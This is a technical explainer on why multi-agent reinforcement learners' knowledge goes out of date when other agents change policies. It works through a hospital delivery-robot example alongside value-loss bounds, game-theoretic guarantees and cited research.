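# Why learned knowledge becomes unreliable when other agents change the world, and what this does to goal achievement

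## What an agent learns alone and what that learning assumes

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, such as a warehouse robot or a program that plays poker. Many agents learn from practice what their actions lead to. The results often depend on what others nearby are doing, so an agent that practised alone, or among others with settled habits, can begin to fail once others behave differently. This can happen even though the agent has forgotten nothing and still works as before. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) treats this as what distinguishes learning among other learners from learning alone. One name for it is the moving target problem.

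In an invented example, a delivery robot carries medicines from a hospital's store room to a ward. A short corridor takes 4 minutes, and a long, wide one takes 6 minutes regardless of traffic. The short corridor is too narrow for two robots, so if two meet there, each needs 10 minutes. The robot practised at night, when no other robot was running.

### What the robot stores

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In its standard model, the Markov decision process, a *state* describes the situation (here, "loaded, at the store-room door"), and an *action* is something the agent can do there, such as taking the short corridor. A *transition rule* gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A *reward* is the number the agent receives after acting. The robot's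 reward here is minus the minutes of the trip, so quicker trips score higher.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. The *value* of a situation is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins published in 1989, shows what "learning" amounts to in such a system. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action. The number estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

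Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has reached, and the maximum is over the actions b available there. The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate, judged by the latest reward and state. The learning rate α sets how much of that error the agent corrects in one update.

Suppose the robot's entry for the short corridor starts at 0 and α is 0.1. The robot drives down the corridor, arrives after 4 minutes and receives −4. Arrival ends the task, so there is no further reward to add. The entry moves to 0 + 0.1 × (−4 − 0) = −0.4. A second trip takes it to −0.76. With enough trips it settles near −4, and the entry for the long corridor settles near −6. The robot then takes the short corridor because its entry is larger.

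The agent has only those two numbers in its table, with no map and no record that the short corridor was empty on every trip. For an agent of this kind, knowledge means stored numbers or rules that fit the world well enough to act on. Some other algorithms learn a model of the transition rule and plan with it. Such a model holds more information, but if it were built from the same night-time trips, its predictions would also depend on the corridor being empty.

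### The assumption behind the table

The table is worth keeping only if the same action in the same state has the same distribution of results whenever the agent takes it. This is called stationarity, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call it the key assumption in defining a Markov decision process. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) states the condition as equal rewards for equal states and actions at two different times. Read literally, that fits only a world without chance. In general, the distributions must be equal.

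*Non-stationarity* means that the results of the same action in the same situation change over time. This report focuses on changes caused by other agents changing their policies.

Q-learning's table provably converges to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and α meets certain conditions. A common pair of conditions, which Maisonhaute and colleagues trace to a 1951 work by Robbins and Monro, requires α to shrink over time, slowly enough for the estimate to recover from a bad start but fast enough for it to settle.

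A shrinking α makes the robot slow to adapt when the world changes. Suppose α is 1/n on the nth trip, which satisfies both conditions and makes the entry a plain average of all trips so far. After 100 solo trips, the entry for the short corridor is −4. If the robot then meets another robot on every trip, the entry falls below −6 only at the 51st meeting. With α fixed at 0.1, it falls below −6 at the fourth meeting, but the estimate never quite settles where results vary by chance. If the engineers switched learning off before putting the robot to work, as they may well have done, the entry stays at −4.

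Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that mainstream AI development assumes stationarity, exogeneity and a "singleton framing". Exogeneity means that the agent's policy does not affect the process that generates the data. The singleton framing treats the system as a lone optimiser and other agents as patterns to predict. This is a position paper and reports no measurements, but the distinction between stationarity and exogeneity is useful because a world can change for reasons unrelated to the agent.

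### Adding a second robot

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has states, as before, but each agent has its own actions and its own reward. The next state and the rewards depend on the *joint* action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. In most versions the agents act simultaneously, so none can see what the others choose before acting.

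Each agent controls only its own part of the joint action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the transition rule that one agent, i, then faces:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over a₋ᵢ, the possible combinations of everyone else's actions. P is the true rule of the game. The weight π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) is the probability of each combination under the others' present policies; if they choose independently, it is the product of their individual probabilities. So Pᵢ, the rule that agent i faces, is an average of P weighted by these probabilities. Expected rewards are averaged in the same way. If the others' policies change, Pᵢ can change even though P does not.

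Suppose a second robot in the hospital sets off at the same time as the first and takes the short corridor with probability p. The short trip takes 10 minutes if both robots choose that corridor and 4 if only one does, so the true rule involves no chance. The first robot's average for the short corridor is 4(1 − p) + 10p = 4 + 6p minutes. This is shorter than the long corridor's 6 minutes only when p is below 1/3.

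If the ward needs the medicine within 7 minutes, a robot that always takes the short corridor succeeds with probability 1 − p, and one that takes the long corridor succeeds every time.

| Probability p that the other robot takes the short corridor | Short corridor, average minutes | Long corridor, minutes | Short corridor, on time | Long corridor, on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
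| 0.2 | 5.2 | 6 | 80% | 100% |
| 1/3 | 6 | 6 | 67% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 0% | 100% |

At p = 0.2 the short corridor is still quicker on average, but a robot that takes it misses the deadline on one delivery in five. The *best response*, the policy that does best against the other agents' current policies, therefore depends on how deliveries are scored as well as on p. If the score is average delivery time, the best response switches to the long corridor at p = 1/3. If only the deadline counts, the long corridor is best whenever p is above zero. A robot practising alone could not have learned this, because both routes always meet the deadline when no other robot is present.

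An *independent learner* learns as if it were alone, treating every other agent as part of its environment. Murphy describes this as treating the other agents as one more source of unmodelled noise. Whether it works depends on how the other agents' policies change, if at all.

### Fixed, changing and responding agents

If the second robot's policy is fixed, the first can adapt by learning. With p steady at 0.5, its entry for the short corridor drifts towards −7 and it switches to the long one. It needs more trips than before because individual trip times now vary between 4 and 10 minutes, but the problem is still an ordinary Markov decision process. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues say that single-agent algorithms suffice here, and *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the same point.

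Another agent's fixed policy can still react to what the learning agent does. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues give the example of tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose the second robot uses whichever corridor the first one used yesterday. Always using the short corridor then takes the first robot 10 minutes a day, and always using the long one takes 6. Alternating takes 5 on average, because the second robot is always in the other corridor. But the first robot can learn to alternate only if its state includes yesterday's route.

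*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports an experiment in which a learning agent trained from scratch with two partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions, starting each episode at a random point in the cycle. Agents with recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, learned to identify the cycle and predict the partners' next actions. Agents without memory did worse. Because the partners never left their cycles, the result shows that agents can learn fixed behaviour even when it is awkward, but it doesn't show what happens when the behaviour changes.

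Suppose instead that the hospital puts the second robot on a new schedule, and p goes from 0 to 0.5 overnight. The first robot's expected reward on its usual route drops from −4 to −7. In general, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) state in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the underlying environment do not. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best response to an opponent that always plays rock, but it stops being the best response as the opponent's policy changes. The other agent doesn't have to be learning for this to happen. For example, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues mention robot football teams that switch between pre-defined behaviours.

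The second robot may also change its policy in response to the first. Trivedi and colleagues use the term endogenous non-stationarity for cases where deploying a policy causes other agents to adapt, which alters the transition rule or the reward. In the corridor, p would then depend on the first robot's own behavior. Even careful use of the night-time data could not have revealed this response, because no other agent was there to respond.

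Trivedi and colleagues go further and claim that exploiting past regularities is self-undermining, because harder exploitation gives others stronger reasons to adapt in ways that make those regularities obsolete. That is plausible where the others lose by the exploitation and have a way to hit back. It is not a general law, and the corridor shows why. A second robot that keeps losing time to meetings may move to the wide corridor for good, which returns p to 0 and makes the first robot's old figure of 4 minutes correct again. (If both robots adapt, each is aiming at a target that the other is moving.)

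Whether a policy counts as fixed or changing depends on what the state includes. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues define a "policy generating function", which takes the history of observations and returns a policy, and they note that it covers learning algorithms such as Q-learning. If the state includes the whole history, even a learner follows a fixed rule. But a whole history never occurs twice, so an agent that learns with a table would visit each entry at most once and learn nothing from it. With any state description short enough to be useful, the learner's behaviour in a given state changes over time.

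### Randomness and hidden information

If the robot's last five trips through the short corridor took 4, 4, 10, 4 and 10 minutes, the differences could be due to chance, something the robot cannot see, or a change in the second robot's policy.

Randomness and change over time are separate properties. *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* (2025) defines dynamics as deterministic if each state and action leads to one certain next state, and as stationary if the transition rule does not depend on time. If a second robot tosses the same coin every morning to choose its corridor, the first robot's world is random but stationary. If the second robot always took the long corridor until Tuesday and has always taken the short one since, the world is non-stationary, even though nothing is random on any given day. More data helps the first robot deal with randomness because its averages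 become more precise, but data from before a change makes its estimates worse.

Hidden information causes a different problem. If the second robot takes the short corridor exactly when it carries a heavy load, and the first robot cannot see the load, two different situations look the same to the first robot. Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that in such a case even an agent that knew the best policy perfectly could not act on it, because it could not tell which state it was in. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that noise or missing information can make an agent's observations seem to depend on the past even when the underlying rules remain intact. A load sensor would solve the first robot's problem, and a memory of earlier trips might too. Neither would make the old figures accurate again if the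 second robot had changed its rule, although both might help the first robot notice the change. In practice the two problems overlap, because an agent usually cannot see the other agent's current policy.

"Non-stationary" also has a narrower technical use. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the word to games with a fixed number of steps, in which a policy may depend on the step number as well as the state. An agent that counts steps can learn a pattern that differs between step 3 and step 9 but repeats in every episode.

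### Three ways to miss the deadline

If p rises from 0 to 0.5 under the 7-minute deadline, the robot, with learning switched off, still has −4 in its table and still takes the short corridor, so half its deliveries are late. The robot has *out-of-date knowledge*, meaning a belief or policy that was correct when the agent learned it but is now wrong because another agent changed something.

On another day the robot's figures are up to date and it has correctly chosen the long corridor, but the second robot has parked across the store-room doorway. The first robot now has *blocked knowledge*, which is still correct but which it cannot use to get the result because another agent has removed the means or the opportunity.

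In another case, the doorway is clear and the robot correctly estimates that the short corridor takes 7 minutes on average and the long one 6, but it still drives into the short corridor. This is a *belief-action gap*, a failure to act on correct knowledge that the agent demonstrably has. Some papers call it the knowing-doing gap.

From the ward, all three problems look like a late delivery. Removing the second robot from the building would not tell them apart, since deliveries would then arrive on time in every case. Two other interventions can distinguish them. Giving the robot the correct value of p fixes out-of-date knowledge, provided the robot uses that value. It does not fix the belief-action gap, but overriding the robot and sending it down the long corridor does. If the doorway is blocked, neither intervention gets the medicine to the ward.

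The diagnosis also depends on exactly which belief is in question. The robot's table only ever held "the short corridor takes 4 minutes", which is false on the worst day, even though "the short corridor takes 4 minutes when it is empty" is still true.

A robot that chooses directly from its table cannot show a belief-action gap, except when it deliberately explores, because its beliefs about the routes and its choice between them come from the same two numbers. In many agents, beliefs and choices are less closely linked. In the actor-critic designs that Maisonhaute and colleagues describe, one component selects actions while another estimates their value, and the two may not always agree. Demonstrating a gap therefore requires measuring both what an agent knows and what that same agent does.

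## Proofs about a fixed policy when other agents change

When the second robot began to use the short corridor on half its trips, the first robot's average time there rose from 4 minutes to 7. That increase is specific to this example, but a more general result bounds the loss of any fixed policy from above, using only the range of the rewards, the discount factor and how much the other agents' behaviour has changed.

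### The largest possible loss

The *total variation distance* measures how much the other agents' behavior changes in a given state. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of their joint actions before and after the change. If the second robot goes from never using the short corridor to using it half the time, two probabilities change by 0.5 each, so the distance is 0.5. Suppose the distance is at most d in every state, rewards lie between 0 and R, and the discount factor is γ. Then no policy can be worth more than R/(1 − γ), the discounted value of receiving R at every step forever.

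We can run the old and new worlds side by side from the same state, using the same random draws wherever possible. The two lists share at least 1 − d of their probability, so we can arrange the draws so that the joint action is the same in both worlds with at least that probability. When it is, the agent's own action also matches, because its policy hasn't changed, and so do the reward and the next state. The same argument applies to the next step. Counting from step 0, the two worlds agree up to and including step t with probability at least (1 − d)ᵗ⁺¹.

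Once the worlds part, assume the worst: the agent would have earned R at every step in the old world and earns nothing in the new one. The expected loss at step t is then at most R[1 − (1 − d)ᵗ⁺¹]. Adding up the discounted losses gives

loss ≤ Σ γᵗ R [1 − (1 − d)ᵗ⁺¹] = dR / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γd))

If γ = 0.99 and the other agents' behaviour shifts by 1% (d = 0.01), the agent can lose up to about 50R, which is half the largest possible value of 100R.

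*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves this in a more general form, for an agent whose model of the world contains errors, such as an out-of-date model of other agents. The result improves on the simulation lemma of Kearns and Singh (2002), which gives a bound of dR/(1 − γ)² here. The usual proof of that lemma adds an error of size d at every step, even in runs where the worlds have already diverged, so the errors can add up to more than 100%.

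| Discount γ | Shift d | Ceiling, as a share of the largest possible value | Older lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 9% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 53% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 9% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 92% | 1,000% |

The two nearly agree for small shifts, so the simpler, older kind of bound remains useful in proofs about agents that change a little at a time. For example, *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) bounds the change in an agent's action values by 2H²Δ, where H is the number of steps and Δ is the size of the policy change. At H = 100, this bound is informative only if Δ is below 0.5%.

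The shift d covers all the other agents together. If ten agents act independently and each shifts by 1%, their joint behaviour can shift by 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and the ceiling at γ = 0.99 rises to 91%. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) similarly concludes from a related theorem that minor changes by individual agents can add up to instability for the rest. *TeamTR* (2026) applies bounds of this type to teams of language-model agents.

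In the corridor, a trip is a single step, so γ is 0 and the ceiling is dR. The possible rewards run from −10 to −4, so R is 6, and d is 0.5. The ceiling is therefore 3 minutes, which is exactly what the robot lost.

Out-of-date knowledge accounts for only 1 of those 3 minutes. The best route now takes 6 minutes, so relearning would save the robot 1 minute, and no route would recover the other 2. The ceiling doesn't separate these two losses, because it compares the same policy before and after the change. Lobel and Parr give a second limit, on the loss from failing to relearn. A policy that was optimal in the old world falls short of the new optimum by at most twice the ceiling. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, twice the ceiling is slightly more than the largest possible value, so the second limit rules nothing out.

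### When one deviation is fatal

In some worlds, the loss exactly equals the ceiling given by the formula. Suppose two robots carry a glass tank, and the first earns R for every step on which the tank stays intact. The second robot never used to let go, but now it does so with probability d at each step, which breaks the tank and ends the reward. The first robot's value falls from R/(1 − γ) to (1 − d)R/(1 − γ(1 − d)), and this drop equals the ceiling. With the numbers above, the value falls from 100R to just under 50R.

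Lobel and Parr prove that the bound is tight with an example of the same structure, in which one state gives reward at every step, another gives none, and the changed world moves the agent from the first to the second with probability d at each step. They point out that this has the same effect as heavier discounting. Here γ(1 − d) replaces γ, so a discount factor of 0.99 becomes about 0.98, and the effective horizon falls from roughly 100 steps to roughly 50. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites the tightness as a reason to improve how agents learn their models, since a better analysis of the same errors can't improve the bound.

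Without discounting, a plan that needs 100 undisturbed steps, each disturbed with probability 1%, succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the plan to succeed nine times in ten, the disturbance rate must be about 0.1% per step.

The expected loss also depends on how the task is scored. If the task gives reward for each completed step instead of only at the end, the finite-horizon version of Lobel and Parr's bound limits the expected loss to 37% of the total, compared with 63% for the all-or-nothing plan, because steps completed before the first disturbance keep their reward.

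The first robot still carries tanks as well as before. If no change in its own behaviour could have saved the tank, its knowledge is blocked, and retraining it would not help. The ceiling is the same whether or not its knowledge is blocked, because the proof is only about reward.

### Errors that the agent can repair

Most disturbances do less lasting damage. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) includes an exact two-player formula for how a fixed policy's value changes when the other player changes its policy. The change in value is a discounted sum over the states visited after the other player's change. Each term compares the other player's new and old action probabilities, weighted by what each action would be worth if the other player returned to its old policy immediately afterwards.

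Suppose no single action by the other player can change that worth by more than u. Each term is then at most du, and the total loss is at most du/(1 − γ). If a deviation loses the agent five steps' reward and everything can then continue as before, u is 5R. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the total loss is at most 5R, compared with 50R if a deviation is fatal.

A similar contrast appears in research on imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each of T steps, with a loss of at most 1 per step. The extra loss can be of order T²ε if ε is measured only on states the expert visits, but it is at most uTε if ε is measured on states the learner itself reaches and one wrong action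 adds at most u to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards. With T = 100, ε = 1% and u = 5, the extra loss is at most 5 in the second case but can be of order 100 in the first, and 100 is the maximum total loss for the task. The theorems concern the learner's own errors rather than other agents, but the reasoning about how one deviation leads to later losses also applies when other agents change the world.

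Whether an agent recovers depends on its policy as well as on the world. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives an example in which one correct action is enough to get back on course. A learner trained only on the expert's runs can still suffer losses of order T²ε there, because the expert never went off course and so never demonstrated the way back. A robot that practised alone may have the same trouble, because it never had to reverse out of a corridor. The relevant u is the loss from a meeting under the robot's actual policy, and this could be far higher than the loss for a robot that has practised reversing.

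An agent may also be able to recover, but only slowly. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) constructs a world in which n steps in the wrong direction take n more steps to undo.

The loss is also small if other agents affect rewards but not what state comes next. The policy then visits the same states with the same probabilities in both worlds, and the loss is at most dR/(1 − γ), which is 1% of the largest possible value with the usual numbers. In *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019) call an agent's effect on transitions its *influence* and measure it on a scale from 0 to 1.

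Even at full influence, the damage is limited if the effect of past states fades quickly. Radanovic and colleagues measure this with a mixing time ω: at each step, the difference between any two distributions over states is multiplied by at most e^(−1/ω). They prove a bound on how far the long-run distribution of states moves when the partner changes. For d = 0.01 and ω = 1, the bound is a total variation distance of 1.6%. For ω = 100, it exceeds the largest possible distance and so gives no information.

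### What other agents cannot take away

All these results need a limit on how far the others move. At d = 1 the ceiling is the whole of R/(1 − γ), which is true of any policy and useful for none. Without such a limit, one can still ask for a policy's *guaranteed value*, the worst expected result over everything the others might do:

guaranteed value of π in state s = minimum over π₋ᵢ of V(s; π, π₋ᵢ)

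The long corridor takes 6 minutes whatever route the second robot chooses, so the first robot can always meet the 7-minute deadline by using it. No change in the second robot's policy can make this knowledge out of date. The short corridor is only guaranteed to take at most 10 minutes, and the first robot's belief that it takes 4 can become false if the second robot's policy changes.

The policy with the best guarantee is sometimes a random one. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper guarantees nothing better than a loss, because the opponent may play scissors. Playing each option with probability 1/3 guarantees a draw on average. (When researchers train an opponent to exploit a fixed policy, the result gives an upper limit on that policy's guaranteed value, as a still better opponent might exist.)

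A guarantee covers only the actions that the model allows. If the second robot can only choose between corridors, taking the long corridor guarantees that the first robot meets its deadline. If the second robot can also park across the store-room doorway, neither route guarantees this. A proof that left out this action could be valid for the model, but the first robot could still miss its deadline in the hospital.

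### Ability and know-how

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced, is one way to state guarantees without numbers. Its formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p is true if the agents in group A have a strategy that makes p true at some point, whatever the other agents do. If p is "the first robot delivers within 7 minutes", the formula is true for the first robot alone, because it can take the long corridor. If p is "the first robot delivers within 4 minutes", the formula is false for that robot alone but true for the two robots as a group, because the second can stay out of the short corridor.

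The formula is true whenever a suitable strategy exists, even if the agent can't identify it. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, illustrate the problem with a traveller at a fork. A sign tells her that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. The paper uses S for "has a strategy", K for "knows that" and H for "knows how". If p stands for prosperity, S p is true because one of the roads leads there, and K S p is true because she has read the sign. H p is false because she doesn't know which road to take.

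K S p requires every situation the traveller cannot rule out to contain some action that works, possibly a different one in each, whereas H p requires the same action to work in all of them. If going left led to prosperity in both situations, she would know how to get there without knowing which situation she was in.

In their logic, H p always implies S p, but an agent can have a strategy without knowing that one exists. A group can also have a strategy without knowing how to carry it out. In one of their examples, three agents vote and any two of them can decide the outcome. Agents a and b know that they can force the result they want, but they don't know how, because they can't tell which of two situations they are in and each calls for a different vote. Agents b and c are also unsure of their situation, but they know how to force the result because the same vote works in both of the situations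 they consider possible.

Other logicians had drawn the distinction earlier. Munindar Singh, who worked on a logic of know-how in the early 1990s, held that knowing how does not reduce to knowing facts. Naumov and Tao cite Jamroga and van der Hoek on the difference between knowing that one has a suitable strategy and knowing what that strategy is.

A traveller who knows that she can reach prosperity, but not which road leads there, shows no belief-action gap when she takes the wrong road. If a tester asked her only whether she could reach prosperity, she would answer correctly, and the tester could wrongly conclude that she had failed to act on what she knew.

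Another agent can remove know-how even when a successful strategy still exists. Suppose a nurse may swap the contents of two medicine cabinets when the robot isn't looking, and the robot has time to open only one. There is always a right cabinet to open, but a robot that cannot detect a swap does not know which one it is, even on days when its belief is right. This is because Naumov and Tao's K requires a belief to be true in every situation the agent cannot rule out. The term "out-of-date knowledge" uses a looser standard, requiring only that a belief was once correct.

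### The price of caution

Most other agents are not trying to make a robot late, so planning for the worst can be wasteful. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues ask whether a predator should assume that its prey will minimise the predator's reward, play its part in an equilibrium or act as a teammate. A guaranteed value is based on the first assumption. In the corridor, planning for the worst makes every trip 2 minutes longer than necessary if the second robot is never there. A hospital that runs both robots could schedule them to avoid each other.

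Radanovic and colleagues state this objection mathematically. Their agent works with a partner over T episodes, and the partner's policy changes between episodes by an amount of order T^(−α), with α above 0. The agent knows the rules of the task, sees the partner's policy after each episode and gives more weight to recent policies. They prove that *regret*, the total shortfall against the best single policy in hindsight, grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero as T grows. If the partner affects only rewards and changes slowly enough, regret is of order T^(1/4), compared with T^(1/2) for an earlier method designed for arbitrary changes in reward. For 10,000 episodes, these values are 10 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

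Those factors may be large, because they grow roughly with the sixth power of the mixing time. The result also depends on the agent continually updating its policy, so it doesn't apply to a robot with learning switched off, no matter how predictable its partner is.

The objection relies on knowing that the other agent is predictable, and that knowledge can also go out of date. Radanovic and colleagues prove that, under a common assumption about computational difficulty, slow change can be necessary for efficient learning. They consider a partner who has full influence on transitions and may change by a fixed amount between episodes, however many episodes there are. Any efficient algorithm whose regret grew more slowly than T with such partners could also solve *online agnostic parity learning*, roughly the task of finding a hidden odd-or-even rule in unreliable data. Researchers widely believe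 that no efficient algorithm can do this. The result depends on that belief and concerns the hardest partners, so it doesn't establish how well an agent could cope with an ordinary person who changes habits abruptly.

A compromise is to prepare for any world within a fixed distance of the usual one. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) concludes that no efficient algorithm for learning to do this can be expected in general when total variation defines the distance, because the worst world within that distance may lead to states that never occur in training. Its guarantee for this case needs an extra assumption about failure states, which give no reward and which the agent can never leave.

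How much caution is worthwhile depends on how bad a mistake would be. The short corridor's threshold of one third assumed that only average time matters. If the hospital counts a late delivery as 60 extra minutes, the threshold drops to 2/66, or about 3%. After 100 trips without a meeting, a robot could be fairly confident that the risk of one is below 3%, since at that rate such a run would happen only about one time in twenty. But those trips are evidence about today's risk only if the second robot has kept the same policy since.

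## Proofs and simulations of agents that all keep learning

Suppose both robots now keep learning in a simple way. Each sees which corridor the other used on the last trip, assumes the other will use it again, and takes whichever route would then be quicker.

Both robots start in the short corridor and need 10 minutes. Each expects to find the other there again, so both switch to the long corridor and take 6 minutes. Each now expects the short corridor to be empty, so both go back to it and meet again. They average 8 minutes and make the 7-minute deadline every second trip. A robot that always took the long corridor would average 6 minutes and never be late.

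Each robot's information is only one trip old, yet its prediction is wrong every time. Faster learning would not help, because the robots already adapt fully to the latest evidence. They cycle because both adapt at once. If only one robot revises its route at a time, one moves to the long corridor after the first meeting, and the other then finds the short corridor empty and stays there. Their trips take 6 and 4 minutes, an average of 5, and neither can save time by switching alone.

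Game theorists call such a combination, in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies, a *Nash equilibrium*. The corridor example has three equilibria. In two of them, one robot takes the short corridor and the other robot takes the other route. In the third, each robot takes the short corridor with probability 1/3, so both routes take 6 minutes on average.

Turn-taking works here because the corridor choice is a *potential game*. Each combination of routes can be given a score of 14 if both robots take the short corridor, 12 if both take the long one, and 10 if they separate. When only one robot switches routes, the score changes by as much as that robot's travel time does, in minutes. For example, leaving a shared short corridor saves the robot 4 minutes and lowers the score from 14 to 10. A robot switches only to save time, so every solo switch lowers the score,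 and the switching soon has to stop. When both robots switch at once, the score goes from 14 to 12 and back to 14, so the switching can continue.

The robots can separate without a timetable for taking turns if each one that wants to switch does so only with probability 1/2. This takes two revisions on average, and they then stay apart.

### One state, several histories

An independent learner has less information than these robots because it doesn't see what the other agent did. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat, 2011) gives formal conditions under which learning partners make the world non-Markovian for such an agent, meaning that the current state and action no longer determine the probabilities of what happens next. The paper introduces the concepts of divergent learning paths and the observability of the effects of others' actions.

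The corridor example illustrates both ideas. Suppose that in one possible history the second robot ran into traffic in the short corridor and now avoids it, while in another it met nobody and still goes that way. The first robot's state is "loaded, at the store-room door" in both cases, but a trip through the short corridor takes 4 minutes after the first history and 10 after the second. The second robot has learned different behavior in the two histories, and the first robot's state does not include that difference.

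Divergence harms a learner only if its effects reach that learner. If the second robot were learning which of two charging points in the basement to use, its policy could vary just as much with its history without changing the first robot's travel times.

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, say that the Markov property and stationarity are critical to the convergence guarantees of most single-agent algorithms. Without them, Q-learning's table of values is no longer guaranteed to converge to the correct values. Two learning robots can explore and shrink their learning rates as the convergence theorem requires, but if each keeps changing its policy, the other's table has no fixed set of correct values to converge to.

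A learner can still succeed without the guarantee. Suppose both robots start with the entries from solo practice, −4 and −6, and update with α = 0.1. As before, the short-corridor entry falls below −6 after the fourth meeting, this time for both robots, so both switch to the long corridor. There they receive the −6 they expect. If neither explores, they stay for good, even though either could now get through the short corridor in 4 minutes. Their short-corridor entry, now −6.06, is too low, but it never gets corrected because neither robot tries that corridor again.

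A single exploratory trip by one robot would raise its entry to −5.86 and send it back to the short corridor, leaving the other on the long one. They would then average 5 minutes. So independent learning can end well here, although the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Why stored experience ages

Many versions of Q-learning store past steps and learn from each one repeatedly, because new experience is hard to collect. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Old records are as good as new ones in a stationary world, but when a partner is also learning, they reflect the policy the partner had at the time, which may have changed since.

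Suppose the first robot has stored ten short-corridor trips of 4 minutes from before the second robot moved in, and ten of 10 minutes from after. Their average, 7 minutes, is wrong whether the second robot is now always in the corridor or never there.

Recording the other robot's route as well would solve part of the problem. "Short corridor, other robot present, 10 minutes" and "short corridor, other robot absent, 4 minutes" stay true even if the second robot's policy changes. The first robot would still have to predict where the second is going today, but that prediction is all it would need to relearn.

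Matignon and colleagues call agents that can observe others' actions in this way joint-action learners, and they point out that these learners need much larger tables. With seven agents and six actions each, independent learners need 42 table entries per state in total, while a table over joint actions needs 6⁷, or 279,936. In many robotic tasks, the agents also can't reliably see each other's actions.

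Old experience also stays useful for longer if the partner changes slowly, but the partner then takes longer to correct its own mistakes.

### When partners explore

Agents can disrupt what their partners have learned even when their own beliefs have not changed, because learning requires them to explore by sometimes trying actions they believe are worse. Matignon and colleagues call this the alter-exploration problem. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one explores is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ten agents that each explore 10% of the time, this is 65%.

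Their survey uses the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998. Two agents each choose a, b or c and both receive the same reward:

| First agent's action | Second agent plays a | Second agent plays b | Second agent plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, when both play a. Early in training, both agents may choose at random. Against a random partner, a yields an average reward of −6.3, b yields −5.7 and c yields 1.7. Each agent correctly learns that c is best against such a partner, and when exploration fades, both play c for a reward of 5. If the first agent then finds that b does better against c, the reward rises to 6, and the second agent can raise it to 7 by switching to b as well. They stop there because an agent that tried a alone would bring them both −30.

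The low estimate for a was accurate while the partner explored, but it understates what the pair could achieve together. By then, however, a is also a terrible response to b, so correcting one agent's beliefs about its partner's current policy would not get the pair to 11.

The robots in the corridor example can have a related problem even when their knowledge is up to date. Both may know that it is best to take different routes, but if each acts on the version that gives it the short corridor, they meet there. Matignon and colleagues call this a Pareto-selection problem, in which there are several best equilibria and agents fail to coordinate if they act on different ones. In Naumov and Tao's terms, the pair has a strategy but may not know how to carry it out.

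### Learning the averages without learning to predict

In *fictitious play*, each player predicts that the other will choose each action as often as it has in the whole past, not just on the last trip, and takes the best response to that prediction. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the long-run frequencies of the players' actions converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1996 that they also converge in potential games, which include the corridor.

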